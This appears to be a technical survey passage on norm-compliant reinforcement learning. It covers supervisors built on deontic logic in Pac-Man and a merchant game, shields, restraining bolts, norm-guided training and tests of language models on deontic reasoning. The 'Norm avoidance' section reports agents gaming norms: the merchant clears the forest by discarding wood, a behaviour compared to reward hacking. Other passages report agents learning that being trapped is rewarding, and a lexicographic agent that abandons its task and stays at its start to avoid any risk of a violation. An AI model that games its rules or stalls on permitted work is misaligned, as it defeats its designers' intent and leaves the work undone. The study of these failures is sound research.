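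The test maze is a 20-by-11 grid with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which move at random. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses a point with every move. The game ends if a ghost catches Pac-Man. If Pac-Man eats one of the two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each. The norm base for "vegan" Pac-Man contains a single prohibition, against eating ghosts.

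### One move, step by step

Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, in column 2, row 5. The supervisor and the policy choose the next move as follows:

1. The supervisor translates the state into facts: pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) and scared.
2. It adds the prohibition from the norm base, ⇒ O(¬eat). This rule has no conditions, so it always applies.
3. It generates the constitutive norms for this position. According to one of them, a ghost in (2,5) is in the "north range" of a Pac-Man in (2,3), because both could move into the cell between them. Another links that fact to the prohibition: scared, north_range, O(¬eat) ⇒ O(¬north).
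4. The theorem prover SPINdle derives O(¬eat), then north_range, then O(¬north). It finds no prohibition on the other moves.
5. The supervisor deletes "north" from the list of possible moves and passes the others to the policy.
6. The policy picks the remaining move with the highest Q-value. If the values are 950 for north, 900 for east, 880 for west and 860 for stopping, Pac-Man goes east.

Nobody knows in advance which way the ghost will go, so the rules count any move that could result in eating a ghost as eating one.

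The supervisor rewrites the constitutive norms for every position, so SPINdle rarely handles more than 50 rules. In the vegan games, it took an average of 1.1 milliseconds and at most 97 on an ordinary laptop.

A norm base can start from a more abstract duty. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) requires Pac-Man to be benevolent and adds that eating a person is not benevolent. If eating a ghost counts as eating a person, the prover can derive the prohibition on moving north from the duty of benevolence. A reader can follow each rule in the derivation, and a designer can remove one without changing the agent.

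The rule in step 3 passes a prohibition down from a general action to a specific one. Neufeld (2023) points out in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this doesn't work for obligations. If an agent ought to negotiate, and paying and talking both count as negotiating, it does not follow that the agent ought to do both. Since it can do only one thing at a time, the two obligations would conflict. Neufeld therefore built a second version of the supervisor, which adds each possible action to the facts in turn and checks whether any obligation is left unfulfilled. This version can handle the duty to negotiate, but it has to run the prover once for every possible action instead of once for every move.

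### When every action is forbidden

Sometimes no move complies. In one state from the logs of Neufeld and colleagues' 2022 tests, Pac-Man is in a corridor with one scared ghost directly to the east and another just around the corner to the north-west. If it goes east or west, it may run into a ghost, and if it stops, the ghost to the east may run into it. The supervisor deletes all three moves, leaving the policy nothing to choose from.

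In such a state the supervisor looks for the "lesser evil". For each possible action, it adds an obligation to perform that action to the facts and runs SPINdle again. The prover's log shows which rules applied and which were defeated. A rule that forbids the action loses to the added obligation, so it counts as defeated. The score is:

score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

The supervisor passes on the action with the highest score. If several tie, it passes on all of them and the policy chooses. In the corridor, all three moves have the same score, so the policy can choose any of them. Neufeld and colleagues took this way of selecting actions from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who settled conflicts between the commands of the Vedas by preferring the norm that conflicted with the fewest others.

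Neufeld and colleagues then added a duty that applies when another duty is violated, modelled on Forrester's gentle murder: if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. When they ran the same state through the supervisor again, going east or west broke both the prohibition on eating ghosts and the new rule, while stopping broke only the prohibition. The supervisor therefore recommended only "stop".

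This is the behaviour required in Forrester's puzzle. The new duty gives Pac-Man no incentive to eat a ghost, because the supervisor calculates the score only when every move is forbidden. But Neufeld and colleagues demonstrated this in only one state and did not report how Pac-Man played whole games under this rule.

One weakness of the score is that it counts rules without regard to their importance. If a rulebook prohibited littering in three separate rules and assault in one, littering would score as worse than assault. Neufeld used this feature in a variant called "unfair vegan" Pac-Man, which has a second rule against eating the blue ghost. In 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate 34 orange ghosts and 2 blue ones, and it ate the blue ones only when it was in a dead end and had no alternative. Repeating a rule is a simple way to give it more weight, but a designer could also repeat one by accident.

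Neufeld also could not prove that the score always picks the action with the fewest violations, because the result depends on how the designer writes the rules. The second version of the supervisor counts unfulfilled obligations directly, and there is a proof that it always picks such an action. This version still treats all violations as equally serious.

### Results over a thousand games

In 2022 Neufeld and colleagues tested each norm base over 1,000 games, usually with an agent that had trained on 250. The table shows the results for a policy they call "hungry", which had learned to chase scared ghosts for points.

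| Norm base | Games won | Mean score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Vegan: eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Vegetarian: eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Vegan, cautious: also avoid the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vegan, over-cautious: also avoid the areas around them | 0% | −175 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

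Under the vegan norm, Pac-Man ate about one-fortieth as many ghosts and won almost as often. Its mean score fell by 398 points. About 340 of those points were lost because it ate fewer ghosts, and the rest were probably lost to detours, since each move deducts a point.

Neufeld and colleagues also tested a simpler approach, a "safe" policy trained with an algorithm that did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so the agent learned to avoid both. Without a supervisor, this policy ate 0.067 ghosts per game and scored 1,208, close to the result of the hungry policy with a supervisor. Adding the supervisor reduced the number of ghosts eaten to 0.020 per game. Noothigattu and colleagues had already trained an agent to respect the vegan norm in 2019, and it ate 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games.

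The case for the supervisor therefore rests more on how easily someone can change the norms than on the number of ghosts saved. The researchers turned the vegan Pac-Man into a vegetarian one by removing the rule about orange ghosts. The hungry policy, which had learned nothing about either norm, immediately began to eat orange ghosts and spare blue ones. The safe policy would have needed new training because it had learned to avoid every ghost.

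The number of test games also affected the results. In the first tests in 2021, with only 100 games per norm base, the hungry policy ate no ghosts under the vegan norm. Over 1,000 games, it ate 43.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) replaced SPINdle with a reasoner for answer set programming and compared the two over another 1,000 games. The logic can therefore be replaced, as long as the new reasoner accepts the same facts and returns a list of actions.

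### Why Pac-Man still ate ghosts

When no move complies, the supervisor saves a report with the positions of all the characters and the available moves. Someone can feed that state back into the supervisor to see which rules applied. In the vegan games, almost all the reports describe Pac-Man in a corridor or corner with a scared ghost on either side. The only other case, a dead end with a ghost at the entrance, occurred once in 2,000 games.

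Neufeld and colleagues give a proof that these are the only two kinds of position in which the vegan norm leaves no compliant move. They argue that two ghosts cannot block three or more directions, which is right for passages one cell wide. But the proof does not cover open areas where a ghost diagonally next to Pac-Man could move into either of two neighbouring cells, so that the cautious rules would forbid both.

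Once Pac-Man is between two scared ghosts, no rule can keep it from eating one. It would have had to turn back several moves earlier, when the rules still allowed it to continue. The supervisor checks only the next move, and the policy was not trained to avoid the trap, since it learned that scared ghosts are worth 200 points.

In early tests of the vegetarian norm, a different kind of failure went unlogged when Pac-Man ate one blue ghost. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered the power pellet's cell at the same moment. The game marks the ghosts as scared as soon as Pac-Man arrives, then determines who eats whom. When the supervisor checked the move, the ghost was not yet scared, so no rule applied. The supervisor applied the logic correctly, but its rules described the game slightly inaccurately.

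The researchers responded by adding a rule against entering certain "dangerous" cells when a ghost is nearby. In a further 100 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts. In the later tests of 1,000 games, it ate none even without this rule, probably because the agent had trained for longer and rarely went near those cells. Neufeld and colleagues note that a less skilled agent was better for finding gaps in the norm base.

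The rule about dangerous cells compensates for the supervisor's inability to look ahead, but someone has to read the logs, recognise the trap and write the rule. This is practical in a small maze, but in a hospital the violation that reveals the trap may be too serious to accept.

### When the policy stalls

The last two rows of the results table are for norms that rule out something the policy relies on. The over-cautious norm base forbids Pac-Man from entering areas of the maze around the power pellets. These areas also contain food pellets, so Pac-Man cannot clear the maze, and it lost all 1,000 games. Neufeld and colleagues observe that obeying the norms, however much this harms performance on the task, will sometimes be desirable, but not always.

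The cautious norm base is more revealing because it leaves the game winnable. It forbids only the cells with power pellets, which Pac-Man does not need to eat, yet the agent won just 13.9% of its games. One reason is that each forbidden cell creates dead ends where ordinary ghosts can corner Pac-Man, who will not step on the power pellet even to escape.

The other reason lies in the policy. Suppose the policy rates moving towards a power pellet highest, and the supervisor removes that move. The second-best option may be to stop. If so, nothing relevant has changed on the next turn, so the policy still rates the forbidden move highest and Pac-Man stops again. Pac-Man stands still until a ghost's movements change the Q-values or a ghost eats it.

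This happens because Q-values assume that the agent will keep following its policy, which a supervised agent cannot always do. The estimates assume that the power pellets are available, and they become misleading wherever the supervisor is about to intervene. The agent's training therefore becomes less useful as the supervisor intervenes more often to enforce the norms.

Neufeld found the same effect with the plain vegan norm in a miniature version of the game with one ghost on a 5-by-3 grid. The agent ate no ghosts in 1,000 games, but its win rate fell from 68.5% to 46.6% and its mean score from 442 to 25. In such a small maze, the agent can rarely go around a scared ghost. The result for the larger maze, where the supervisor barely reduced wins, therefore depends on a layout with plenty of other routes.

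### Permission after a first violation

Neufeld and colleagues also tried norms that change during a game. In the "all-or-nothing" version, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but once it has eaten one, it may eat any others. In the "switch" version, once it has eaten one, it may eat only ghosts of the same colour. The supervisor records the first violation as a fact for the rest of the game, and this triggers a defeater that blocks the prohibition.

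| Norm base | Violations in 1,000 games | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Vegan | At most 43 | 43 |
| All-or-nothing | 55 | 97 |
| Switch | 57 | 68 |

The agent ate more ghosts, as expected, because the norms now permitted eating some of them, but it also committed more violations. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the extra ghosts brought extra reward, which affected what the agent learned and led it into more situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. They suggest that a designer should at least withhold the reward for anything that results from a violation.

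The explanation is plausible, because the supervisor blocks forbidden moves without making their results any less rewarding, so an agent that is still learning can discover that being trapped is rewarding. But the evidence is thin, because if violations occur at random, counts of 43 and 57 in 1,000 games could easily come from the same underlying rate. Showing that the agent had learned to seek out the trap would require more games or a comparison of how often it approaches scared ghosts.

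Ordinary rulebooks contain similar provisions. For example, a driver who has missed the last legal place to turn may get permission to turn somewhere else. A person who abused this rule would be acting in bad faith, but a reward-maximising agent that did so would only be doing what its training favours. Researchers have since also used the supervisor's verdicts during training, so that the policy itself learns to comply.

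### Shields computed in advance

Safety engineers use a related technique called *shielding*, which Alshiekh and colleagues applied to reinforcement learning in 2018. A shield also sits between an agent and its environment and blocks unsafe actions. It can either limit the agent to safe actions before it chooses, as the supervisor does, or correct the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

The designer states what counts as safe in *linear temporal logic*, whose formulas describe sequences of states. G(p) means that p holds now and in every later state, and X(p) means that p holds in the next one. For example, G(¬crash) means that the agent never crashes. Before the agent starts work, a program combines such a formula with a simplified model of the environment, including anything that might act against the agent. As Neufeld describes it, the program calculates how likely each action in each state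 is to lead to a violation of the formula, and the shield blocks actions for which this probability is high.

With a good model of how ghosts move, a shield could therefore turn Pac-Man away from a corridor several moves before the ghosts trapped him, which the supervisor cannot do. But somebody has to build that model. Changing the norms also means computing a new shield, whereas the supervisor can accept a new rule in the middle of a game and requires only the current state.

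Temporal logic also has no operator for obligation. G(p) cannot express "p is obligatory", because when the agent does ¬p, G(p) is false, while the obligation is still in force and the agent has violated it. Neufeld proves that no formula of temporal logic can stand for an obligation and also be true of exactly the sequences that comply with it. The proof relies on the fact that nobody can violate a permission. Every sequence therefore complies with "you may stay at home", including one that also complies with "you must go". These two statements are negations of each other, so if compliance were the same as truth, a statement and its negation would both be true of that sequence.

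Temporal logic can often describe the behaviour that complies with a norm. If the norm is "when the light is red, be stationary", the compliant sequences are those that satisfy G(red → stationary). Neufeld wrote an algorithm that produces such formulas from a set of norms by testing every combination of facts, so each additional fact doubles the work. The algorithm builds exceptions and priorities into the formula, so a reader can no longer see which restriction comes from which norm.

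Duties that follow a violation cause more serious problems. Neufeld illustrates this with a merchant who collects wood and ore in a forest and takes them to market. The merchant must not enter dangerous areas, and if bandits attack, it must negotiate, which it can do by giving up its goods. The only way out of the area around its home goes through a dangerous area. After that, it can choose between a safe route and another dangerous one.

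| Method | What the merchant does |
|---|---|
| Temporal logic, full compliance | It can never leave the area around its home |
| Temporal logic, fallback duty accepted as compliance | It goes through both dangerous areas and gives up its goods each time |
| Supervisor | It goes through the first dangerous area, gives up its goods, then takes the safe route |

The third row shows the intended behavior. A sequence either satisfies a formula or does not, so the designer has to decide whether violating the first duty but fulfilling the fallback duty should count as satisfying it. If it does not count, the duty to negotiate has no effect, and if it does, the duty to avoid danger has none. The supervisor can use both duties because it seeks full compliance first and the lesser evil only when that fails.

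Neufeld ran the supervisor on this problem but worked out the two temporal-logic results by hand, without building a shield. The comparison is also limited to a single formula, and Neufeld leaves open whether several formulas, some for ideal behaviour and some for the next best, could do better. For a norm without a fallback duty, such as never colliding with a pedestrian, a shield's ability to look ahead is probably more useful than the supervisor's richer logic.

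### What the supervisor guarantees

Neufeld and colleagues prove that the supervisor's first check returns either an empty list or a list of actions that break no norm in the theory. The proof assumes the logic's usual conditions, which are that the facts are consistent and the priorities contain no cycle. The guarantee holds for any policy, whether the agent is well trained, badly trained or moving at random.

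The guarantee covers one move at a time, so the agent may have no compliant move on the next turn and may never finish its task. It also covers compliance only as the theory represents it. Eating the ghost in the power pellet's cell violated the vegetarian norm in the actual game, but the move was permitted under the theory.

The explanations are limited in the same way. If Pac-Man goes east, the log can show why the supervisor forbade north, but not why the policy ranked east above west, because that ranking depends on the learned Q-values.

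Speed could also become a problem outside the game, because the agent has to wait for the prover before every action. Finding a lesser evil took 46 milliseconds on average, about 40 times as long as an ordinary check, and a larger set of facts and norms would take longer. In an emergency, an agent is more likely to need the slower check and less able to wait for it.

In Pac-Man, the program reads directly from the game where the ghosts are and whether they are scared, so the facts are always correct. A hospital robot would have to infer from a camera image whether the person ahead is a patient on a stretcher or a porter with an empty one, and the supervisor would treat the robot's best guess as a fact.

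## Training agents to follow norms

A filter can stop Pac-Man from eating a ghost, but it cannot teach the agent to avoid corridors where two ghosts will trap it. For that, the norms have to affect what the agent learns. In *norm-guided reinforcement learning*, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, the agent may try any action during training, but it receives a penalty whenever the theorem prover derives that the action is forbidden.

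### Two values for every action

The agent learns two Q-values for each action. One estimates the future reward from the task, as usual, and the other estimates future penalties. Each training move has four steps:

1. The agent chooses an action, such as moving north.
2. The supervisor translates the state into facts, and SPINdle checks whether O(¬north) follows from these facts and the norms.
3. If it does, the agent receives a penalty of −1, and otherwise 0. It also receives the game's usual points.
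4. The agent uses the points to update the task value and the penalty to update the norm value.

Learning with several separate rewards is called *multi-objective reinforcement learning*. Suppose Pac-Man has these three moves:

| Move | Task value | Norm value |
|---|---|---|
| North, into a scared ghost | 950 | −1 |
| East, into a corridor with a scared ghost at each end | 900 | −0.6 |
| West, into an open part of the maze | 880 | 0 |

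The filter would remove only north, and Pac-Man would go east into the trap. The norm value for east is already negative because it includes violations that are likely to happen later.

An agent can combine the values in two ways. A *lexicographic* agent keeps only the moves with the best norm value and uses the task value to choose among them, so it goes west. A *scalarised* agent multiplies the norm value by a weight, w, and adds the task value. It goes west if w is greater than 70.

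### Does the size of the penalty matter?

Choosing the size of a penalty is a common problem in reinforcement learning, because an agent will accept a small penalty for a large enough reward. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies count as *ethical*, meaning that no other policy has a better norm value in any state. Changing the penalty from 1 to 2 doubles the norm value of every policy, so their order stays the same, and so does the set of ethical policies.

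This resolves the question for a lexicographic agent, which uses only the order. For a scalarised agent, choosing the penalty amounts to choosing w. With w = 60, Pac-Man goes north if the penalty is 1 and west if it is 2. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved in 2021 that a large enough weight exists whenever there is an ethical policy, but someone still has to find that weight.

The proof also assumes the same penalty for every violation. If assault and littering should have different penalties, the ratio between them matters again.

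### Results in Pac-Man

The first tests used the 5-by-3 grid with one ghost, where the filter had sharply reduced wins. The agents trained on 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. The lexicographic and scalarised agents learned the same policy, so they share a row.

| Agent | Games won | Mean score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary, with filter | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
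| Norm-guided | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided, with filter | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Norm-guided training reduced the number of ghosts eaten by five-sixths without lowering the win rate. Pac-Man still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games, but adding the filter reduced this to one, so almost all of these violations were avoidable. The theorem describes an ideal policy, which the agent had not learned after 9,000 training games.

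In the larger maze with two ghosts, the agent can't store a value for every state, so it estimates values from a few features, such as the number of ghosts one step away. After 300 training games, the scalarised agent ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 test games, compared with 43 for an ordinary agent with a filter and 21 for a scalarised agent with a filter. The difference between 34 and 43 could easily be due to chance, but the evidence that the combination beats the filter alone is stronger.

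The lexicographic agent failed in this maze because it stayed at its starting point, where it had no chance of violating a norm. An agent that puts compliance strictly first will give up its task to avoid even a tiny estimated risk of a violation.

### Counting violations

A single fixed penalty cannot represent a duty that applies only after another duty is violated. The merchant can leave home only through a dangerous area that it is forbidden to enter. Once there, it must negotiate with the bandits by giving up its goods, but it receives the same penalty whether it negotiates or fights. Neufeld (2024) showed in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* that a norm-guided merchant therefore fights and keeps its goods.

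Neufeld's solution is to record how many obligations each action leaves unfulfilled. The agent then chooses in three stages:

1. Keep the actions with the best norm value.
2. Among these, keep the ones that violate the fewest norms now.
3. Among these, choose the one with the best task value.

The merchant gives up its goods because that violates one norm, while fighting would violate two. It also correctly avoids the second dangerous area.

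The count matters only when moves have the same norm value, as fighting and negotiating do in the merchant's game. Where outcomes are more random, learned estimates would rarely tie exactly, so the count might never be used. The norm value reflects only whether a move violates any norm, not how many it violates. An agent would therefore choose one move that breaks five norms over two consecutive moves that break one each.

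Neufeld also tested a map where avoiding the second dangerous area forces the merchant through two others later. The trained merchant entered the second area, breaking the norm once to avoid breaking it twice. The supervisor would never allow this, because it permits a violation only when every available action is a violation.

Whether this is good behaviour depends on the norm. It is sensible for a merchant choosing a route, but few people would accept a robot that injured one patient because it predicted that it would otherwise injure two. The merchant's choice also depends on γ, the number that makes later rewards and penalties count for less. Designers don't usually choose γ with this moral question in mind. With γ = 0.9, violations 5 and 8 moves ahead together count as 1.02, slightly more than one violation now. If they were 7 and 10 moves ahead, they would count as 0.83, and the merchant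 would stay out of the second area.

Running a theorem prover at every training step is slow, so Neufeld built a table in advance that lists the number of violations for every combination of relevant facts and actions. The table took about half a second to build for the merchant and reduced training time by more than 99%, but each additional fact doubles its size.

### Duties with deadlines

The prover evaluates one state and one action at a time, so it can't handle a duty to do something by sunset. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL), the language of shields, is better suited to such duties because it describes sequences of states. In LTL, p U q means that p remains true until q becomes true. If the merchant must reach the market before sunset, it breaks this duty when ¬market U sunset is true from the time it is at home.

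LTL can express which sequences comply with an obligation, but not the obligation itself. Even expressing compliance can be difficult when a norm concerns an action. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni used formulas that refer only to states, so they had to describe cutting down a tree as a change from "at a tree" to "at cut wood". A merchant who walks from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood is already lying makes the same change, so a formula that forbids cutting trees also forbids this walk.

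Contrary-to-duty obligations are a more basic problem. Neufeld and colleagues proved that, except in some special cases, expressing the merchant's two duties in a single formula makes one of them redundant.

### Restraining bolts

Using a separate formula for each norm avoids this problem. In 2019 De Giacomo and colleagues introduced *restraining bolts*, named after the devices that keep droids obedient in *Star Wars*. A restraining bolt is a set of temporal formulas, each with a reward for satisfying it. A program converts each formula into an *automaton*, a simple machine that tracks the relevant history. For the sunset duty, the automaton records whether the merchant has been at home and has not yet reached the market. The agent receives the automaton's state along with the game's, so its policy can depend on what happened earlier.

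Rewarding compliance works badly for conditional norms. An agent complies with "if you are at a tree, do not cut it" whenever it is somewhere else, so it earns the reward for as long as it can keep the game going. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan calculated that no such reward would work for a merchant agent on a small map with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9. The reward must exceed 103.1 points per step to stop the merchant from cutting the tree, but it must be less than 60.0 to stop the merchant from staying among the bandits and collecting the reward while it repeatedly fails to escape.

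Their *normative restraining bolts* instead penalise violations, so an agent gains nothing from a norm that is not in force. They tested three sets of norms on the merchant, training it on 5,000 games for each set.

| Norms | Rewards and penalties | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid dangerous areas; if attacked in one, give up your goods | −5 for entering; −120 for not giving up the goods | It gives up its goods in the first area and avoids the second |
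| Do not cut trees, except when you are carrying no wood | −100 for cutting a tree; +100 if carrying no wood | It cuts one tree |
| Reach the market before sunset | −50 for being late | It takes a shorter, less profitable route |

In the first row, each automaton resets after a violation. Without this change, once the merchant entered the first dangerous area, the automaton would have kept penalising it at every step, so the merchant would have had no reason to avoid the second area. In the second row, the reward for the exception cancels the penalty.

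The penalties do not match the seriousness of the violations. Entering a dangerous area breaks the main duty but carries a penalty of only 5 points, while breaking the fallback duty carries a penalty of 120, presumably because the merchant has more to gain by keeping its goods. Neufeld and colleagues found these numbers by trial and error. Penalty sizes therefore matter again, although norm-guided learning was supposed to make them irrelevant, and a change in the price of wood could make the merchant start breaking the rules. Neufeld and colleagues suggest using multi-objective methods to calculate the smallest penalties that would work.

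### Improving a policy within a constraint

Another approach is to search for the best policy among only those that satisfy the norm, which requires no penalty. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) write the norm in a *stit* ("sees to it that") logic. An obligation in this logic might require an agent to see to it that, with a probability of at least 0.5, it reaches its goal without falling into a pit.

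Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the constraint. It then goes through the states one by one and lists the actions that keep the probability of success high enough. If one of these would increase the task reward, the algorithm adopts it. It stops when no single change improves the policy.

Makarova and Abbas prove that every policy the algorithm produces satisfies the constraint and that the last one is a *local optimum*, meaning that no permitted change to what it does in a single state would improve it, though changing two states together might. They tested the algorithm on one problem with four states and another with six. It found the best policy in the first but got stuck on a worse one in the second. Adding random changes helped it escape, but for a constraint about avoiding a hazard on the way to a goal, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

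The proof also seems to have a gap, because the algorithm compares the probability of success from each state with the threshold. Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel with a probability of at least 0.5. It has a 0.6 probability of reaching the lift, and from there a slow method always succeeds, while a quicker one succeeds with a probability of 0.6. At the lift, the quicker method passes the check because 0.6 is above 0.5. But the probability of success from the start is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which violates the constraint.

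The algorithm also needs to know the probabilities of every action's outcomes, whereas the merchant and Pac-Man could learn without them. Deontic logic plays a smaller part here than in the other methods. The algorithm uses only the condition inside the obligation and does not handle conflicting norms.

### Advisers who argue about exceptions

In the systems described so far, the designer supplies a single set of norms. Alcaraz combines norm-guided learning with the stakeholders of the Jiminy architecture in a system called π-NoCCHIO, where π is the usual symbol for a policy. The learning agent, which will do anything for a reward, corresponds to Pinocchio, and a group of advisers corresponds to Jiminy Cricket.

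The advisers argue about whether each norm applies in the current situation. In one example, the norms forbid speeding and stopping on the road. Each norm has its own network of arguments, some giving reasons to set it aside and others attacking those reasons. The current facts determine which arguments the advisers can use. If the norm still applies after the argument and the agent breaks it, the judge reports a violation, and the agent learns from that report as well as from its task reward.

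An earlier system by Alcaraz and others, AJAR, combined the advisers' judgement and the task reward into one number. π-NoCCHIO keeps them separate and gives priority to the norms. Alcaraz tested it in four versions of a taxi game, tracked reward and norm violations during training, and compared ordinary lexicographic selection with a variant called δ-lexicographic selection.

Writing all the arguments by hand would be a lot of work, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data. It looks for reasons that make a norm inapplicable and further reasons that reinstate it. This addresses one of the main drawbacks of explicit norms, though the extracted exceptions will include any bad habits recorded in the data.

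### Norm avoidance

While developing π-NoCCHIO, Alcaraz noticed that an agent can learn to make a norm inapplicable instead of complying with it. He calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designer did not intend.

The merchant's exception for cutting trees shows how this could happen. The merchant may cut a tree only when it is carrying no wood, so it could cut one, throw the wood away and cut the next, felling the whole forest without a violation. In the actual game, a penalty for dropping goods outside the market discourages this, but that penalty is part of the task and unrelated to protecting trees.

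Norm-guided learning does not discourage an agent from avoiding a norm by making it inapplicable, because avoidance and compliance both have a norm value of 0. The agent therefore chooses whichever brings more task reward, even when norms take priority over that reward. A stricter penalty would only make avoidance more attractive compared with open violation. A filter that blocks forbidden actions would not stop the merchant either, since each of its moves is permitted.

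Avoiding a norm is often harmless. Someone who never borrows a book never has a duty to return one, and a driver who wants to stop can leave a road where stopping is forbidden. A remedy therefore has to distinguish these cases from abuse. Alcaraz compares several remedies in settings that vary three conditions:

- The agent itself makes the norm inapplicable, or something outside its control does.
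- The agent can or cannot reach its goal while complying fully.
- The agent does or does not have a second goal that requires it to pass through a state where the norm stops applying.

These conditions matter because they affect how we would judge a person. We would not blame the hospital robot for waiting in a corridor when a porter brings a stretcher through, but we would blame it if it had pushed the stretcher there itself. If the robot had to move the stretcher for some other task, the exception would be a side effect, and it would be harder to say whether the robot had done wrong.

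A designer could rewrite the merchant's exception so that it applies only if the merchant has never carried wood. A restraining bolt can express this, since its automaton keeps track of past events. But the designer has to anticipate the trick, and an agent that plays thousands of games may well find one that the designer missed.

### Training or filtering?

The main advantage of training is foresight. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose route includes a private road. A filter would stop the car at the entrance, and the car would have to turn round. If the street leading there were one-way, the car would have to break one rule or another. A car trained with the norms could have chosen a different route at the start. Foresight is also why training reduced Pac-Man's wins so little in the small maze, where filtering reduced them by a third.

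The filter gives a stronger guarantee because it removes forbidden moves however badly the agent has learned. A trained agent may violate a norm because it has not had enough practice. Using both gave the best compliance in the larger maze and nearly the best in the small one, with more wins. However, the agent then has to wait for the prover or a lookup in a precomputed table before every move.

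Filtering also works better when the norms change. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* tested a change that allowed Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. With the filter, an ordinary agent ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones in 1,000 games. The norm-guided agent had to train again, and even then it avoided both kinds. Its features did not include the ghosts' colour, so it could not learn the norm, even though the prover could apply it. With colour added to its features, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones.

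Training also makes violations harder to explain, because the learned values indicate how much violation the agent expects but not which norms it would break. Neufeld suggests running the prover again whenever the recorded count shows a violation, to identify the norms the agent broke. This still would not explain why the agent chose the action.

All this evidence comes from very small environments: two Pac-Man mazes, a few maps for the merchant, some taxi games and two problems with at most six states. Most of the agents in the Pac-Man and merchant tests stored their value estimates in a table, and those in the larger maze used a simple weighted sum of features. Neufeld and colleagues leave neural networks and driving simulators to future work. The lexicographic Pac-Man that refused to move suggests that the theorems about ideal policies may be of limited help with neural networks. A neural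 network also has to estimate its values, and it will rarely estimate the risk of a violation as exactly zero.

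## How well language models reason about obligation and permission

In Pac-Man and the merchant's game, other software detected when an agent had broken a norm, whereas a language model has to interpret the norm itself. It may infer correctly what follows from a norm but misapply the norm to a case, or apply it correctly and then act against it. Since 2025, researchers have tested what models infer from norms and how they apply them to cases. None of the tests described here covers a model released since mid-2026, so the scores probably understate what current systems can do.

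### Single steps of reasoning

For *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (October 2025) wrote 640 problems, each with one premise and one possible conclusion. For example, does "It is mandatory not to litter" follow from "You are not permitted to litter"? The problems cover 11 patterns, including free choice and Alf Ross's puzzle about the letter. The table shows how often three models from 2024 gave the expected answer. For the column "with examples", the prompt included one solved problem for each pattern.

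| Step | Expected answer | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with examples | Llama 3.3 70B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is permitted, so A is obligatory | Does not follow | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A is not permitted, so A is not obligatory | Follows | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| A is not permitted, so not doing A is obligatory | Follows | 72% | 90% | 85% | 67% |
| A is obligatory, so A is permitted | Follows | 57% | 82% | 82% | 68% |
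| A or B is permitted, so A is permitted | Follows | 90% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| A is permitted, so A or B is permitted | Does not follow | 57% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| A is obligatory, so A or B is obligatory | Does not follow | 40% | 100% | 10% | 68% |

The published results appear to mix up the two steps about permission and "or", because the column labels contradict the paper's text and one of its examples. This report corrects the figures for those steps.

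The second and fourth steps are logically equivalent, yet GPT-4o always accepted the second and often rejected the fourth. The wording partly explains this. One of the five phrases for permission was "you can choose to", and GPT-4o rejected the inference from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health". This is sensible, since a duty leaves no choice. If the five phrases were equally common, this one would appear in about a fifth of the problems, which is roughly the share GPT-4o got wrong when given examples. Without examples, it got more than twice as many wrong.

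Ordinary usage may explain some of the other errors. "You may go" suggests that you don't have to, but "you may not go" doesn't suggest this. A model trained on everyday text could therefore accept one step and reject the other. The two answers must agree in a program that derives permissions from a rulebook.

### Choosing the standard of correctness

Standard deontic logic gives the opposite of the expected answer for each of the last three steps in the table. Ozeki and colleagues based the expected answers on human intuitions described in earlier research and did not test people. Problems involving these three steps make up 160 of the 640, so a flawless theorem prover for standard deontic logic would score 75%, while GPT-4o scored 84% without being given examples.

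A model that disagrees with the logic on these problems may therefore be reasoning as people do, which would count against the logic.

Some reasoning is mistaken by either standard. Llama 3.3 70B accepted almost every instance of all three steps, but the two steps about permission together imply that if anything is permitted, everything is, as with the free-choice principle. Checking a model's answers for consistency reveals this problem without first settling which logic is right.

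Test designers cannot rely only on intuitions about single sentences to decide which answers are correct, because the answers also have to make sense together. In an example from *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, an unrestricted free-choice rule yields permission not to pay a bill that someone ought to pay.

The solved examples raised GPT-4o's score to 100% on all three disputed steps. But one example was the letter puzzle itself, with the expected answer, so the improvement shows only that GPT-4o can adopt a standard from a prompt. Ozeki and colleagues also suspect superficial pattern matching. When asked to reason step by step instead, GPT-4o answered every problem of the letter type as expected, but its accuracy on the third step in the table fell from 72% to 32%.

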